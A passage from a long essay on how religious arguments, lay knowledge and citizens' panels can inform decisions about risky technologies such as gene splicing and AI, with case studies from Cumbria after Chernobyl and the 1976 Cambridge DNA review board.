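The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought that Rawls asked too much of religious citizens, some of whom cannot separate their political reasons from their faith. In "Religion in the Public Sphere" (2006), he proposed that people should be free to argue in religious language in ordinary public debate, even if they cannot find a secular equivalent. Only parliaments, courts and government departments would have to use reasons accessible to everyone. Habermas wanted non-believers to help translate religious arguments for use in these institutions, and to stay open to the possibility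 that they contain some truth.

Habermas had attempted such a translation in a 2001 speech. According to Genesis, God created human beings in his own image. He took this to mean, among other things, that no human being stands above another as a creator stands above a creature. He concluded that someone who designs another person's genes to suit their own preferences might undermine the equal freedom that people owe one another. An atheist can consider that argument and also reject it, perhaps by pointing out that parents already shape their children in ways the children never chose.

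Rawls and Habermas would both want the final law to have a public justification, but they differ on who has to provide it and when. Habermas's account fits the events of 1980 better. Three religious officials raised the alarm partly in religious terms, and a public body that included a rabbi and employed a philosopher worked out what those terms might mean to everyone else. If the officials had waited until they had a full secular argument, they might not have written at all. But Rawls's requirement would not have stopped them, because anyone could already understand their complaint about missing oversight.

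### What "playing God" becomes in secular terms

The President's Commission went through the possible meanings of "playing God" one by one. If it means interfering with nature, then doctors do it whenever they prescribe spectacles. If it means crossing the boundaries between species, then people do it when they breed mules. The commission concluded that the rational core of the phrase was a warning that people may lack the knowledge to foresee the consequences of their actions, or the wisdom to cope with them. One can set out the translated argument like this:

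1. People cannot foresee everything that a new technology will do.
2. Some mistakes, such as releasing a harmful organism that reproduces, may be impossible to undo.
3. Before risking such a mistake, people should allow for the possibility that their own estimate of the risk is wrong.
4. Therefore they should demand stronger evidence of safety for an irreversible step than for a reversible one.

God does not appear in any of these steps, and the third can make a large difference to the numbers. Suppose scientists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose also that there is one chance in a thousand that the calculation contains a serious error, and that in this case the real risk is one in a hundred. The overall risk is

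(0.999 × 0.000001) + (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000011

or about 11 in a million, which is eleven times the scientists' figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that they are mistaken. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this kind of argument about particle colliders in a 2010 paper.

The translation preserves some of what people mean by "playing God" better than the rest. The chapter on *Religious Perspectives* lists five distinctions between human beings and God that the phrase can express:

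| Religious claim | Closest secular claim | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| People lack God's knowledge of outcomes | Forecasts can be wrong, so allow for error | Little |
| People lack God's power over outcomes | Do not release what nobody can recall | Little |
| People judge from a narrow and often selfish point of view | Someone with no stake should check the decision | The idea of sin, which affects the checker too |
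| Some decisions about the beginning and end of life belong to God | Nobody should make them for another person without consent | The belief that consent would not make them right |
| The fundamental secrets of life belong to God | None that most non-believers would accept | The whole claim |

The biggest loss in translating a religious objection into a question of risk is that a prohibition becomes a demand for evidence about safety. Someone who accepts the translated argument should let the work proceed once it is safe enough, but someone who thinks the act itself is forbidden will still object. After *Splicing Life* came out, a contributor to The Christian Science Monitor was disturbed that witnesses at a congressional hearing seemed to be discussing how to proceed with human genetic engineering, not whether to. One would expect this once everyone treats the objection as a question of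 risk.

The commission does not deserve all the blame for this. The scholars whom the religious organisations had appointed did not defend an absolute prohibition, so the translation could not have lost one. The commission also did not dismiss every objection that went beyond consequences, and it thought that whether making part-human hybrids would be wrong in itself deserved serious study. Some theologians also find the phrase unhelpful. The Protestant Allen Verhey considered it too indiscriminate to guide anyone, and Ted Peters saw no theological reason to leave human nature unchanged.

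The requirement to translate religious arguments into secular terms can also count against going ahead with a technology. Rabbi Barry Freundel argued that if people's best analysis of costs and benefits favours an action, they should take it, because God will take care of what they could not have foreseen. That belief makes an unforeseen disaster less worrying, but it has no secular equivalent, so a government could not use it to justify exposing non-believers to a risk.

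### The Vatican and evangelical leaders on AI

In January 2025, the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial intelligence. It presents human intelligence as a gift from God and asks whether particular uses of AI promote human dignity and the common good. It follows the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, under which a decision belongs at the most local level that can handle it, and expects appropriate responses from "all levels of society" as the effects of AI become clearer. This approach is sensible for a technology that damages schools or workplaces gradually, because people can observe the damage and change course. It is less useful against a sudden catastrophe, when the effects may become clear too late.

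In May 2025, the American evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote an open letter to President Donald Trump. They wanted the United States to lead in AI, and they supported rapid development of tools that would cure diseases and solve practical problems. But they opposed building autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody knew how to control, and they suggested an advisory council to consider what AI should do as well as what it could do. The pastors had less formal authority than a pope, but evangelicals were among Trump's most loyal supporters, so he had a political reason to listen. Their position resembles Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment, since they wanted to give up one kind of machine and continue developing the rest of AI.

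Pope Leo XIV went into far more detail in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, which is among the most authoritative forms of papal teaching. According to the Vatican's official release notice, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years after Leo XIII's encyclical *Rerum Novarum*. *Rerum Novarum* called for better pay and conditions for workers during the Industrial Revolution.

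In his new encyclical, published on 25 May, Pope Leo asked for political involvement "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". The relevant passage, paragraph 106, refers to adopting AI, although The Straits Times' *Pope Leo urges world to ‘slow down’ on AI* presents it as an appeal to governments to slow AI's development. The difference matters because a government could delay the use of AI in courts or hospitals while companies went on training more powerful systems. Leo also urged AI companies to compete less fiercely, which would affect development.

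Leo wanted strong laws, independent oversight, users who understand the technology and a political system that "does not abdicate its responsibility". He did not want data ownership left entirely to private companies, and he considered it impermissible to entrust lethal decisions to AI systems. His list gives governments the main responsibility and includes no special role for the Church. He added that some people have more power than others to make a difference, but that "no one is without responsibility".

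Most of these proposals don't depend on religious belief, and an atheist could support independent oversight for the same reasons as a Catholic. The comparison with the Tower of Babel, which people in the Bible built out of pride, is more distinctively religious. But when a pope argues in terms that everyone shares, his argument depends less on his being pope. He mainly adds an audience, since the Church has 1.4 billion members and governments notice what he says. The encyclical also gives a reason for caution about relying on religious authority, because Leo acknowledged that the Church had not forcefully condemned the transatlantic slave trade until the nineteenth century, and he apologised for it.

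Leo returned to the subject of restraint outside the encyclical. Wysocki (2026) wrote in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’* that Leo had been talking about a pause long before the uproar of September 2026. A pause is a stronger measure than adopting AI more slowly, and a government would need to know which work to stop and what would allow it to resume.

### Jewish, Muslim, Buddhist and Hindu writers on AI

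Writers in other traditions have mostly asked how people should use AI and who is answerable for it. Rabbi Daniel Nevins held that people remain responsible for what their machines do, in an opinion on autonomous machines that the law committee of American Conservative Judaism approved in 2019. The Muslim scholars Amana Raquib, Bilal Channa, Talat Zubair and Junaid Qadir proposed in 2022 that developers judge AI by the higher purposes of Islamic law, which traditionally include protecting life, intellect and property. A person of any faith could use either idea, but neither determines which systems are too dangerous to build.

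The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom draws a more demanding rule from Buddhism. He thinks that AI should help to reduce suffering and that those who want to use an application should have to show that it does no harm. This would reverse the burden of proof in gene splicing in 1982, when the President's Commission observed that critics of most such research had to prove it dangerous. Taken literally, the rule would rule out almost every application, because nobody can prove that an application will never hurt anyone. A government would have to decide how much evidence was enough.

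The Indian-American writer Rajiv Malhotra, who draws on Hindu thought, is more concerned about power. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power* (2021), he argues that companies can use AI to manipulate people's desires and weaken their control over their own lives, and that India risks becoming dependent on foreign technology. His concern about manipulation is easy to express in secular terms, but his objection to treating the mind as a mere computer depends more on Hindu ideas about consciousness, and many non-Hindus would dispute it. Like the other writers discussed here, he cannot speak for a whole religion.

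### Companies and religious endorsement

AI companies can also gain a reputation for responsibility by working with religious leaders. In 2020 Microsoft and IBM joined the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life in signing the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles that includes transparency, inclusion and privacy. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in 2023, and Buddhist, Hindu and other leaders followed at a ceremony in Hiroshima in 2024. The signatories made their commitment publicly, so critics can cite it against them. But the Rome Call has no inspectors or penalties, so a company can gain that reputation without changing much.

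A similar worry arose in May 2026, when Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the Vatican's presentation of *Magnifica Humanitas*. According to The Straits Times, he said that every company building the most advanced AI, including his own, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". He thought these companies needed outside scrutiny. His admission supported Pope Leo's case for independent oversight, but it was easier for Anthropic than giving a critic the power to stop a product. Appearing beside the pope may also have made the company look more trustworthy than its rivals.

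If religious leaders refused to meet companies at all, they would know less about the technology they were judging. They could instead endorse a company only if it does something outsiders can check, such as publishing the results of independent safety tests, and publicly withdraw the endorsement if the company stops.

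## The case for including the wider public

In a 1990 article Daniel Fiorino, who worked on policy at the US Environmental Protection Agency, gave three arguments for including ordinary people in decisions about risk:

1. People have a right to a say in risks that others impose on them.
2. Lay people know things that experts miss.
3. People accept decisions more readily if they took part in making them.

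Each argument can fail without the others failing. The neighbours of a virus laboratory may know nothing useful about viruses and still have a right to a say in what happens there. They may also have noticed a fault that the staff missed, even if consulting them makes them angrier.

### The right to a say

Some people worry more about a hazardous waste site near their homes than about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, although radon is the greater danger. Fiorino (1989), in *Technical and Democratic Values in Risk Analysis*, denied that this was irrational. He thought lay people also care about who bears a risk, whether the community can control its source, and whether the institutions responsible deserve trust. A householder can reduce radon by improving ventilation, but has no control over a waste site that somebody else chose to put there.

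Experts might take such concerns into account and reach a better answer than the public would, but the philosopher David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to conclude that they should therefore decide. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognising them, but he denies that this gives those people authority: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor, for example, may be right that a patient should give up drinking but still have no right to take the patient's alcohol away.

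Estlund thinks expertise can justify power, but only if every reasonable citizen could accept the expert's claim to know best. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he applied this test to the idea of giving extra votes to economists or college graduates. A reasonable citizen might suspect that such people share some bias that outweighs their education, and this suspicion blocks their claim to rule even if it is wrong. Similarly, someone might reasonably suspect that physicists who have devoted their careers to colliders value the results more than other people do.

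The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Estlund was answering, replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" seems a better reason for having power than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test came close to a circular defence of democracy. Estlund's case for equal votes doesn't depend on numbers alone, since he thinks that ranking some citizens above others needs a special justification and giving them equal votes does not. But Caplan has a point, because whoever decides which citizens count as reasonable largely decides who may rule.

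### The right to a competent decision

The philosopher Jason Brennan applies Estlund's question to voters instead. Each voter has a tiny share of power over everyone else, so one can ask what entitles an ignorant voter to even that share. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (Brennan, 2011) compares voters to jurors. It imagines three juries: one ignores the evidence, another believes bizarre conspiracy theories, and a third convicts a man for being a Muslim. Brennan thinks it would be unjust to enforce any of these verdicts, even one that happened to be correct, because the jurors exposed the defendant to a serious risk by deciding so carelessly.

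Brennan derives from such cases a "competence principle", under which it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, as a result of a decision made incompetently or in a morally unreasonable way. Governments make many decisions of this kind, and voters choose the governments. Brennan concludes that only citizens who can show some competence should be allowed to vote, a form of "epistocracy", or rule by those who know.

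Brennan thinks he avoids the expert/boss fallacy. In a 2011 comment at Econlib, he distinguished the claim that expertise entitles someone to power from the claim that someone's incompetence is a reason not to make others submit to their power. He relies only on the second claim, which would justify taking power from some people but not, by itself, giving it to anyone else. He concedes that any restriction on voting would seem to fail Estlund's test, because reasonable people could object to it, but he thinks universal suffrage is the greater injustice.

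Estlund's test, which predates Brennan's article, suggests an answer to it. If a government takes the vote away from some citizens, the rest rule over them, so those excluded need a reason they could accept. They could reasonably doubt that the people who wrote the competence exam were impartial. The two philosophers therefore disagree mainly about whether it is worse to be ruled by incompetent people or to be excluded on grounds one can reasonably reject.

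Expert rule also faces a practical difficulty. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, argues that obeying an expert helps citizens only if they can identify the right expert and work out what the expert's instructions require more reliably than they could judge the matter themselves. Respected AI researchers disagree about how dangerous their work is, and a citizen who cannot tell which of them is right may find it no easier to tell which to obey.

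Brennan's comparison with juries is also only a limited objection to public participation. Jurors are ordinary people, and courts expect them to listen to the evidence and judge it fairly, not to have law degrees. The competence principle would count heavily against a referendum on virus research in which most voters had read nothing about it, but much less against a group of citizens who had spent several weekends questioning scientists on both sides. The principle also applies to the scientists, whose experiments can impose a serious risk on people who never agreed to it. Their careers may depend on the decision, and a court would dismiss a juror with such a stake in the verdict.

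### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl nuclear accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. Scientists and politicians dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June, the government banned farmers in the worst-affected areas from moving or slaughtering their sheep, and said the ban would last three weeks. The last restrictions ended 26 years later. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed hill farmers about what had gone wrong and published his findings in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992).

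According to Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, a lamb gets rid of about half the caesium in its body every 12 days. Officials had found lambs with 1,500 becquerels per kilogram, a measure of radioactivity, when the limit was 1,000. After three weeks, such a lamb should have had about

1,500 × 0.5<sup>21/12</sup> ≈ 450

becquerels per kilogram, well below the limit, provided that it ate no more caesium. The scientists assumed that the new grass would be clean, because clay binds caesium and keeps it out of plants. But they had learned this from lowland soils, and the Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil that leaves caesium free to enter the roots. The lambs kept eating contaminated grass. *Ecological lessons from the Chernobyl accident*, a later scientific review, confirms that the official advice rested on studies of lowland soils.

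The farmers knew things about sheep and hills that the scientists did not:

- The scientists advised them to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys. There was so little of this grass that, as one farmer put it, the sheep would have reduced it to a desert in days, which would also have harmed the next year's breeding.
- An official suggested bought-in feed such as straw, and a farmer said he had never heard of a sheep that would even look at it.
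- To test whether a mineral called bentonite could lock up the caesium, scientists fenced sheep into treated plots on the hillside. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming would lose condition in pens and spoil the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the trials for that reason.

The farmers also saw how uncertain the measurements were. One watched 13 or 14 sheep fail a radiation test, but only three failed when the tester checked them again. Holding a counter against a sheep is hard when it keeps moving. The farmers were used to uncertainty in their own work, and the scientists lost credibility by sounding so confident and then not admitting their mistakes.

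The farmers did not discover the mistake about the soil, though. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known how long the caesium would last and had informed the government, which ignored them. Consulting a wider range of scientists might have prevented the most serious error, while consulting farmers would have prevented several smaller but costly ones.

The farmers were not always right either. Many of them thought that the caesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex on the coast, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957 and the authorities had hidden much of what happened. Scientists answered that the mix of two kinds of caesium, one of which decays much faster than the other, matched fresh fuel from Chernobyl. It later emerged that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl, and the rest from sources including the 1957 fire and weapons tests. The farmers were right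 to doubt such a confident denial, but mostly because officials had misled them before. They could not measure how much Sellafield had contributed.

A similar failure seems to have occurred in Cumbria during the foot and mouth epidemic of 2001. A local person quoted in *The Health and Social Consequences of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic* recalled officials searching by helicopter for half a million sheep that did not exist, because it was May and their figures came from a June count, when the lambs were running about. *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* reports that researchers have repeatedly found local knowledge more sensitive to local conditions than expert knowledge. But researchers who study public discontent with experts often choose such cases, so the cases do not show how often experts are right.

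### Where experience counts as expertise

The sociologists Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, accept that the Cumbrian farmers were experts but reject the conclusion that lay people in general are. They dislike the phrase "lay expertise" because a lay person is by definition not an expert. They call people like the farmers "experience-based experts", members of small groups who have specialist knowledge but no certificates. The farmers should have had a part in designing the bentonite trials because they kept sheep on those hills, which gave them a claim that a London accountant did not have.

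Experience alone does not make someone an expert, either. Collins and Evans point out that someone can spend many mornings lying in bed without becoming an expert at it, because anyone can do it immediately. They also argue that scientists have no special authority outside their own fields. A physicist's opinion on the escape of a virus should therefore carry no more weight as expertise than the accountant's.

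Two groups can combine their expertise only if at least one understands the other's well enough to discuss it. Collins and Evans call this "interactional expertise", and it doesn't require being able to do the other group's work. The government scientists could have acquired enough of it to learn from the farmers, but seemed reluctant to do so. When one group cannot speak the other's language, Collins and Evans suggest a go-between, such as a scientist from an environmental group. American AIDS activists learned the scientific language themselves to influence clinical trials.

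This limit greatly narrows the argument from lay knowledge. In a decision about a pathogen laboratory, the technicians, cleaners and maintenance staff may know how often people break the safety rules. But nobody has experienced a mirror bacterium spreading through the soil or an AI system beyond human control, so the public cannot have learned about these dangers as the farmers learned about sheep. Collins and Evans also separate expertise from political rights, however. The accountant has nothing to teach the scientists about caesium, but still has a citizen's claim to a say in how much contamination the country should tolerate.

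### When majorities are right

Even people with no special experience might do well as a group. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each person has a 60 per cent chance of choosing it. If three people decide independently, the chance that at least two are right is

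0.6<sup>3</sup> + 3 × 0.6<sup>2</sup> × 0.4 = 0.648

or about 65 per cent. With 101 people, a majority needs at least 51 correct votes. Adding up the chances of every result from 51 to 101 gives

P = Σ<sub>k=51…101</sub> C(101, k) × 0.6<sup>k</sup> × 0.4<sup>101−k</sup> ≈ 0.98

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 101. The majority is therefore right about 98 per cent of the time, which is better than a single expert who is right 90 per cent of the time. But if each person has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time. A larger group magnifies whatever tendency its members have, including a tendency to be wrong.

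Experts can also form groups. If five experts are each right 90 per cent of the time and decide independently, their majority is right about 99 per cent of the time. The theorem therefore gives no general reason to prefer the public.

The figures also depend on people making their mistakes independently, which they are unlikely to do if they have all heard the same briefing. Suppose that a briefing is sound four times out of five and misleading the rest of the time. After a sound briefing, each person has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and after a misleading one, only 20 per cent. Overall, each person is still right 60 per cent of the time:

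(0.8 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.6

But the majority of 101 people is now almost certain to be right if the briefing is sound and wrong if it is misleading. Overall, it is right about 80 per cent of the time rather than 98, and adding another thousand people would not help. Newspapers and social media have the same effect when most people rely on the same few sources.

Even an imperfect briefing can be much better than none. If the same 101 people would each have been right only 45 per cent of the time without one, their majority would have been right about 16 per cent of the time. Hearing from experts who disagree would be better still. The harder problem is that many decisions about technology have no provably correct answer. Condorcet's theorem may apply to whether a virus is likely to escape, but it is much less clear that it applies to whether the risk is worth taking.

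### The argument from diversity

The political theorist Hélène Landemore gives a different reason to trust large groups. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that people who think in different ways can solve problems that similar people cannot, even if the similar people are individually cleverer. Nobody can tell in advance which ways of thinking a political problem will need. Landemore therefore thinks it safest to include everyone, or a random sample when the group would be too large for a discussion.

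She relies partly on a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who also ran a computer simulation. In the simulation, 2,000 numbers are arranged in a circle, and each problem-solver looks for a high number by checking three fixed distances ahead. It moves whenever it finds a higher number and stops when it can't, and another member of the team then continues from that point. The best individual problem-solvers tend to use similar distances, so they get stuck in the same places. Teams chosen at random use a greater variety of distances, and on average they reached slightly higher numbers than teams of the best problem-solvers.

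In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked Hong and Page's theorem. Hong and Page assume that somebody in the pool can improve on any solution that is not the best possible, so a large random team will include everyone it needs and cannot get stuck. They also assume a pool so large that the team of the "best" consists of copies of a single problem-solver, who sometimes gets stuck. Thompson argues that these assumptions leave little to prove.

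Even if the theorem is sound, it would be hard to apply to restrictions on technology. The problem-solvers in it all agree on which of two numbers is higher, but a physicist and a person with no interest in physics may disagree about which of two policies is better. The problem-solvers also always recognise an improvement, whereas most citizens could not tell whether a new air filter made a laboratory safer.

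A more modest version of Landemore's argument is still plausible. The bentonite trials needed a sheep farmer more than another soil chemist. People from outside a field can also change the question, for example by asking whether anyone needs the experiment. Tickner notes that participation can reveal uncertainties and alternatives that decision-makers would otherwise overlook. The National Academies warn that an account of a risk from only one perspective will be inadequate for people with a very different one. This supports inviting people who would notice different things, which may require careful selection as well as large numbers.

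### Acceptance and public relations

People may obey a rule more willingly if they helped to make it, and this can matter more than small differences in the rule's quality. An expert might design the best quarantine, but if half the population ignores it, a slightly worse one that people follow will save more lives. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues more generally that how people decide can affect which options they have, so non-experts choosing imperfectly from better options may do better than experts choosing perfectly from worse ones.

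Participation does not reliably lead people to accept a decision, though. Fiorino, in *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process*, describes Dorothy Nelkin's research on disputes over a nuclear power plant in New York State and a runway at Boston's airport. Bringing in experts increased the conflict, because people trusted whichever experts supported their side. Fiorino also discusses Robert Reich, who wanted officials to encourage public debate but warned that it could create controversy. Fiorino adds the danger that people may expect more influence over decisions than political institutions give them.

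People can also go on accepting a restriction for longer than they should. In Cumbria, relations improved once farmers helped to take the measurements and discussed the results with local officials and independent scientists, though Nisbet reports that they never came to trust central government. For about twenty years, these discussions favoured keeping the existing system of testing every sheep before sale, which farmers had good reason to want because it reassured their customers. The restrictions finally ended because officials calculated in 2011 that even people who ate a lot of the lamb would receive at most about a fifth of the usual yearly reference dose of radiation. The testing, which most people accepted, may therefore have continued for years after it had stopped protecting anyone.

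Organisers who consult the public to win acceptance may be satisfied with a process that makes people feel better and changes nothing. Fiorino's other two arguments, that people have a right to a say and that they know something useful, give organisers a reason to listen even when the answer is unwelcome. The Cumbrian farmers saw official communication as a way of explaining decisions already made. One of them accused Sellafield of "sponsoring this, that and the other in order to blackmail local feeling".

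The same risk arises with AI. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, proposes using public concern to shape the technology, which he expects to "ease anxiety, and boost adoption". Rose works on AI at IBM and previously helped Meta consult the public. He openly acknowledges that public anxiety is a commercial risk for companies, but he also thinks the public should define the values and priorities while experts put them into practice. He mentions a council that could start by giving advice and later exercise oversight.

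If the aim is higher adoption, a consultation that persuades people to use less AI has failed, even if it showed exactly what they wanted. Rose also cites Taiwan, where trust in the government reportedly rose from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020 after the government introduced new ways of consulting people online. But Taiwan also elected a new government in 2016 and handled the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic unusually well, so consultation is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

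A company can consult the public honestly while hoping for approval, as long as it is prepared to change its plans. Outsiders can judge whether it is prepared to do so partly by the timing, since people consulted after the company has built its system can do little more than comment on it. They can also look at the questions. A company that asks how its AI should talk to users, but never whether it should build a more powerful one, has already made the main decision. A consultation would be more convincing if the company announced beforehand which results would lead it to delay or cancel a product, and then published the results whatever they were.

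## How citizens' panels work and what they have decided

A consultation is most useful when it includes people who would not have come forward by themselves, and a citizens' panel is one way to find them. Its organisers choose ordinary people, usually by lottery, to hear evidence on a question, discuss it and make recommendations. People often call a large panel a citizens' assembly. Panel members spend days or even months on a subject, whereas an opinion poll records what people think before they have looked into it. But the organisers make many decisions along the way, and any of these can affect the result.

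A panel that ended in November 2026 illustrates the usual procedure. The European Commission, the European Union's executive, brought together about 150 people to discuss "democratic resilience", or how well democracies cope with pressures such as disinformation. AI was one of several topics.

### Setting the question and choosing the members

The body that commissions a panel normally sets its question. *European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience*, by Missions Publiques, one of the firms that ran the Commission's panel, gives the two questions members had to answer: how to make democracies stronger and more resilient, and what the EU should do so that everyone can take part in democracy, building on a strategy the Commission had published the year before. Members who thought the strategy misguided could say so, but nobody had asked them for a different one. Similarly, a panel asked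 how to make a new technology safe is unlikely to answer that nobody should develop it. A commissioning body can reduce this bias by letting its critics help write the question or letting the panel change it.

Choosing participants by lottery is called sortition, and a specialist organisation often runs the draw. According to the European Commission's *Shaping the future of democracy in Europe*, recruiters from the Sortition Foundation went door to door in randomly selected places, and interested residents entered a second draw for the 150 seats. Because entry was voluntary, people who work at weekends, lack childcare or distrust the EU were more likely to refuse.

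The recruiters then balance the panel by choosing volunteers so that it resembles the population in features such as age, sex and region. This corrects only for features that the recruiters record. Suppose that half of the population trusts the government and half does not, and that 10 per cent of the trusting half volunteers but only 5 per cent of the other half. Two-thirds of the volunteers will then trust the government. A panel with the right numbers of men, women, young and old may still include too many people who trust the government. Recruiters could ask volunteers about their trust in government, or their attitude to the technology, and balance the panel for that too.

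The size of the panel also matters. If a group makes up 5 per cent of the population, the chance that a purely random panel of 12 includes none of its members is

0.95<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.54

or about 54 per cent. A random panel of 150 would include seven or eight of them on average, and the chance of its including none is only about 1 in 2,200. But large panels usually do much of their work in small groups. If 150 people sit at 15 tables of ten, eight members of the minority can be present at eight tables at most, so the other seven tables will not hear from them.

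Even a panel of 150 people is too small to include everyone whose interests matter. If one person in 2,000 has a disease that a disputed gene therapy might cure, a random panel of that size has about a 7 per cent chance of including anyone with the disease. The organisers should therefore invite such people as witnesses. They can also reserve seats, as the European Commission does for people from every member state. Malta has only about 0.1 per cent of the EU's population, so a purely random panel would usually leave it out. Reserved seats give the Maltese more than their share of the votes, though too few to make much difference.

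### Evidence, discussion and the vote

Members need a briefing before they discuss the question, and the European panel had a "Knowledge Committee" of experts to provide it. Whoever picks the experts has considerable influence, because everyone on the panel hears the same briefing and may repeat its mistakes. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests that 100 Americans chosen by lottery should select the "constitutions" that guide AI models. They would spend three months learning about AI from material compiled by experts in government and industry. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would probably do much of the compiling and checking. AI companies would therefore help to educate the people judging their work, so it would be fairer to let the companies' critics write part of the material.

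Panel members can usually question experts, but the organisers often decide which experts appear. Giving each side equal time can make a fringe theory look as respectable as one that nearly every scientist accepts, while dividing time in proportion to the number of scientists on each side can exclude a lone critic who happens to be right. Members rely less on the organisers' judgement if they can call their own witnesses.

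Facilitators then guide the discussion, keeping time and trying to make sure everyone speaks. But a facilitator who summarises what people have said can also emphasise some ideas and leave out others. The format matters too. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a trial in which 41 residents of Camden, in London, discussed social care online. The organisers put them in audio-only rooms for part of the time, partly to see whether this made it easier to speak up. It did not seem to help much, and several people said they would rather have seen one another.

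Panel members vote, but the organisers usually choose the voting rule. In a panel of 150, a proposal with 90 supporters passes if it needs a simple majority (76 votes) but fails if it needs two-thirds (100 votes). Requiring unanimity gives each member a veto, which encourages vague wording. A panel that votes on proposals one at a time may approve 20 that together cost more than any member would be willing to spend.

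On the European panel, the firms that ran the sessions helped members draft their recommendations, and the whole panel then voted on them. Such help is hard to avoid because 150 people cannot write a document together, but a professional drafter can unintentionally soften a demand. Publishing the votes for each proposal and the dissenters' reasons, as the Warnock Committee did, lets readers see how much agreement there was.

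Finally, the commissioning body decides what to do with the recommendations, and in most cases it can ignore them. The Commission has sometimes acted on them. *Treating all generations fairly* (2026) reports that it based a strategy on the work of a panel on fairness between generations, which finished in November 2025. But the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU, has warned that such exercises often lack effective follow-up and leave people unsure whether they influenced anything, according to The Brussels Times' *EU body warns local action key to reviving democracy throughout Europe*. Governments can also respond selectively. A minister who accepts 20 of 23 recommendations appears to have listened, even if the other three were the ones that would have restricted something. Selective responses are harder to hide when a government promises beforehand to answer every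 recommendation in writing, with reasons.

### The Cambridge review board

Lay people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ruled on hazardous research in their own city in 1976, long before citizens' panels were common. Harvard University was planning a special laboratory there for recombinant DNA research, which some scientists had paused until the Asilomar conference.

On 8 June 1976 the Boston Phoenix, a local weekly, ran the words "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* recounts how the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, then called a public hearing. Vellucci had long feuded with Harvard and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park. He warned that a microorganism could be "just as destructive as a full scale monster". The hearing took place on 23 June, the day the NIH released its guidelines for recombinant DNA research.

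After a second crowded hearing on 7 July, the city council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The moratorium covered experiments that needed the two strictest levels of physical containment, known as P3 and P4. The council later extended it by another three months. The council also voted to create a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to study the matter.

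James Sullivan, the city manager, chose the board himself. He explained his reasoning in a letter to the council, issued by the City of Cambridge (1976). Some people had suggested a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he thought that the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted a board of scientists. Sullivan answered that scientists were the ones disagreeing about the hazards, so it would be very hard to find any who understood the subject and had not already made up their minds. He decided on residents from different walks of life. His letter lists:

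- the city's health commissioner, as chairman
- a businessman who had been mayor
- a former city councillor
- a structural engineer
- a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases
- a public health nurse who was also a social worker
- a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors
- a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee

The membership apparently changed a little. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually* also counts eight members but names the former mayor, Daniel Hayes, as chairman, while Cambridge Day counts seven and includes a scholar of urban development. None of the members had done biological research, but they were not a cross-section of the city. Half of the people in Sullivan's letter worked in health care or for a hospital, which probably helped them follow the evidence. Sullivan could also have influenced the verdict by choosing different people, which a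 lottery would have prevented.

The board had to decide whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in the city. It could ask for laboratory plans and for reports from the universities' safety committees, and could hire consultants if Sullivan approved. Its instructions did not mention biological weapons or the ethics of altering genes, which the organisers of Asilomar had also left out. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who was working on recombinant DNA at the time, later complained that people had "completely ignored" deliberate misuse and talked almost entirely about accidents.

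Both sides campaigned while the board was meeting. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on DNA, recalled setting up stalls in the street and inviting council representatives to visit laboratories. A residents' committee wrote to a local newspaper that a nuclear accident would at least kill people quickly, while a DNA accident might kill them slowly and painfully.

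The members met twice a week for about four months and ran their meetings like a jury, hearing both sides. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. Cambridge Day reports that the scientists who favoured the research had the more polished argument and that the existing data supported them. It is difficult to tell whether the polish or the data persuaded the board, as it is with a jury when one side has a better lawyer.

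In January 1977, the council received the board's unanimous recommendation to let the research continue under the NIH guidelines with some additional safeguards. The scientists who praised the board's work included George Wald, a prominent opponent of the research at Harvard, and Matthew Meselson, who chaired the university's biochemistry department.

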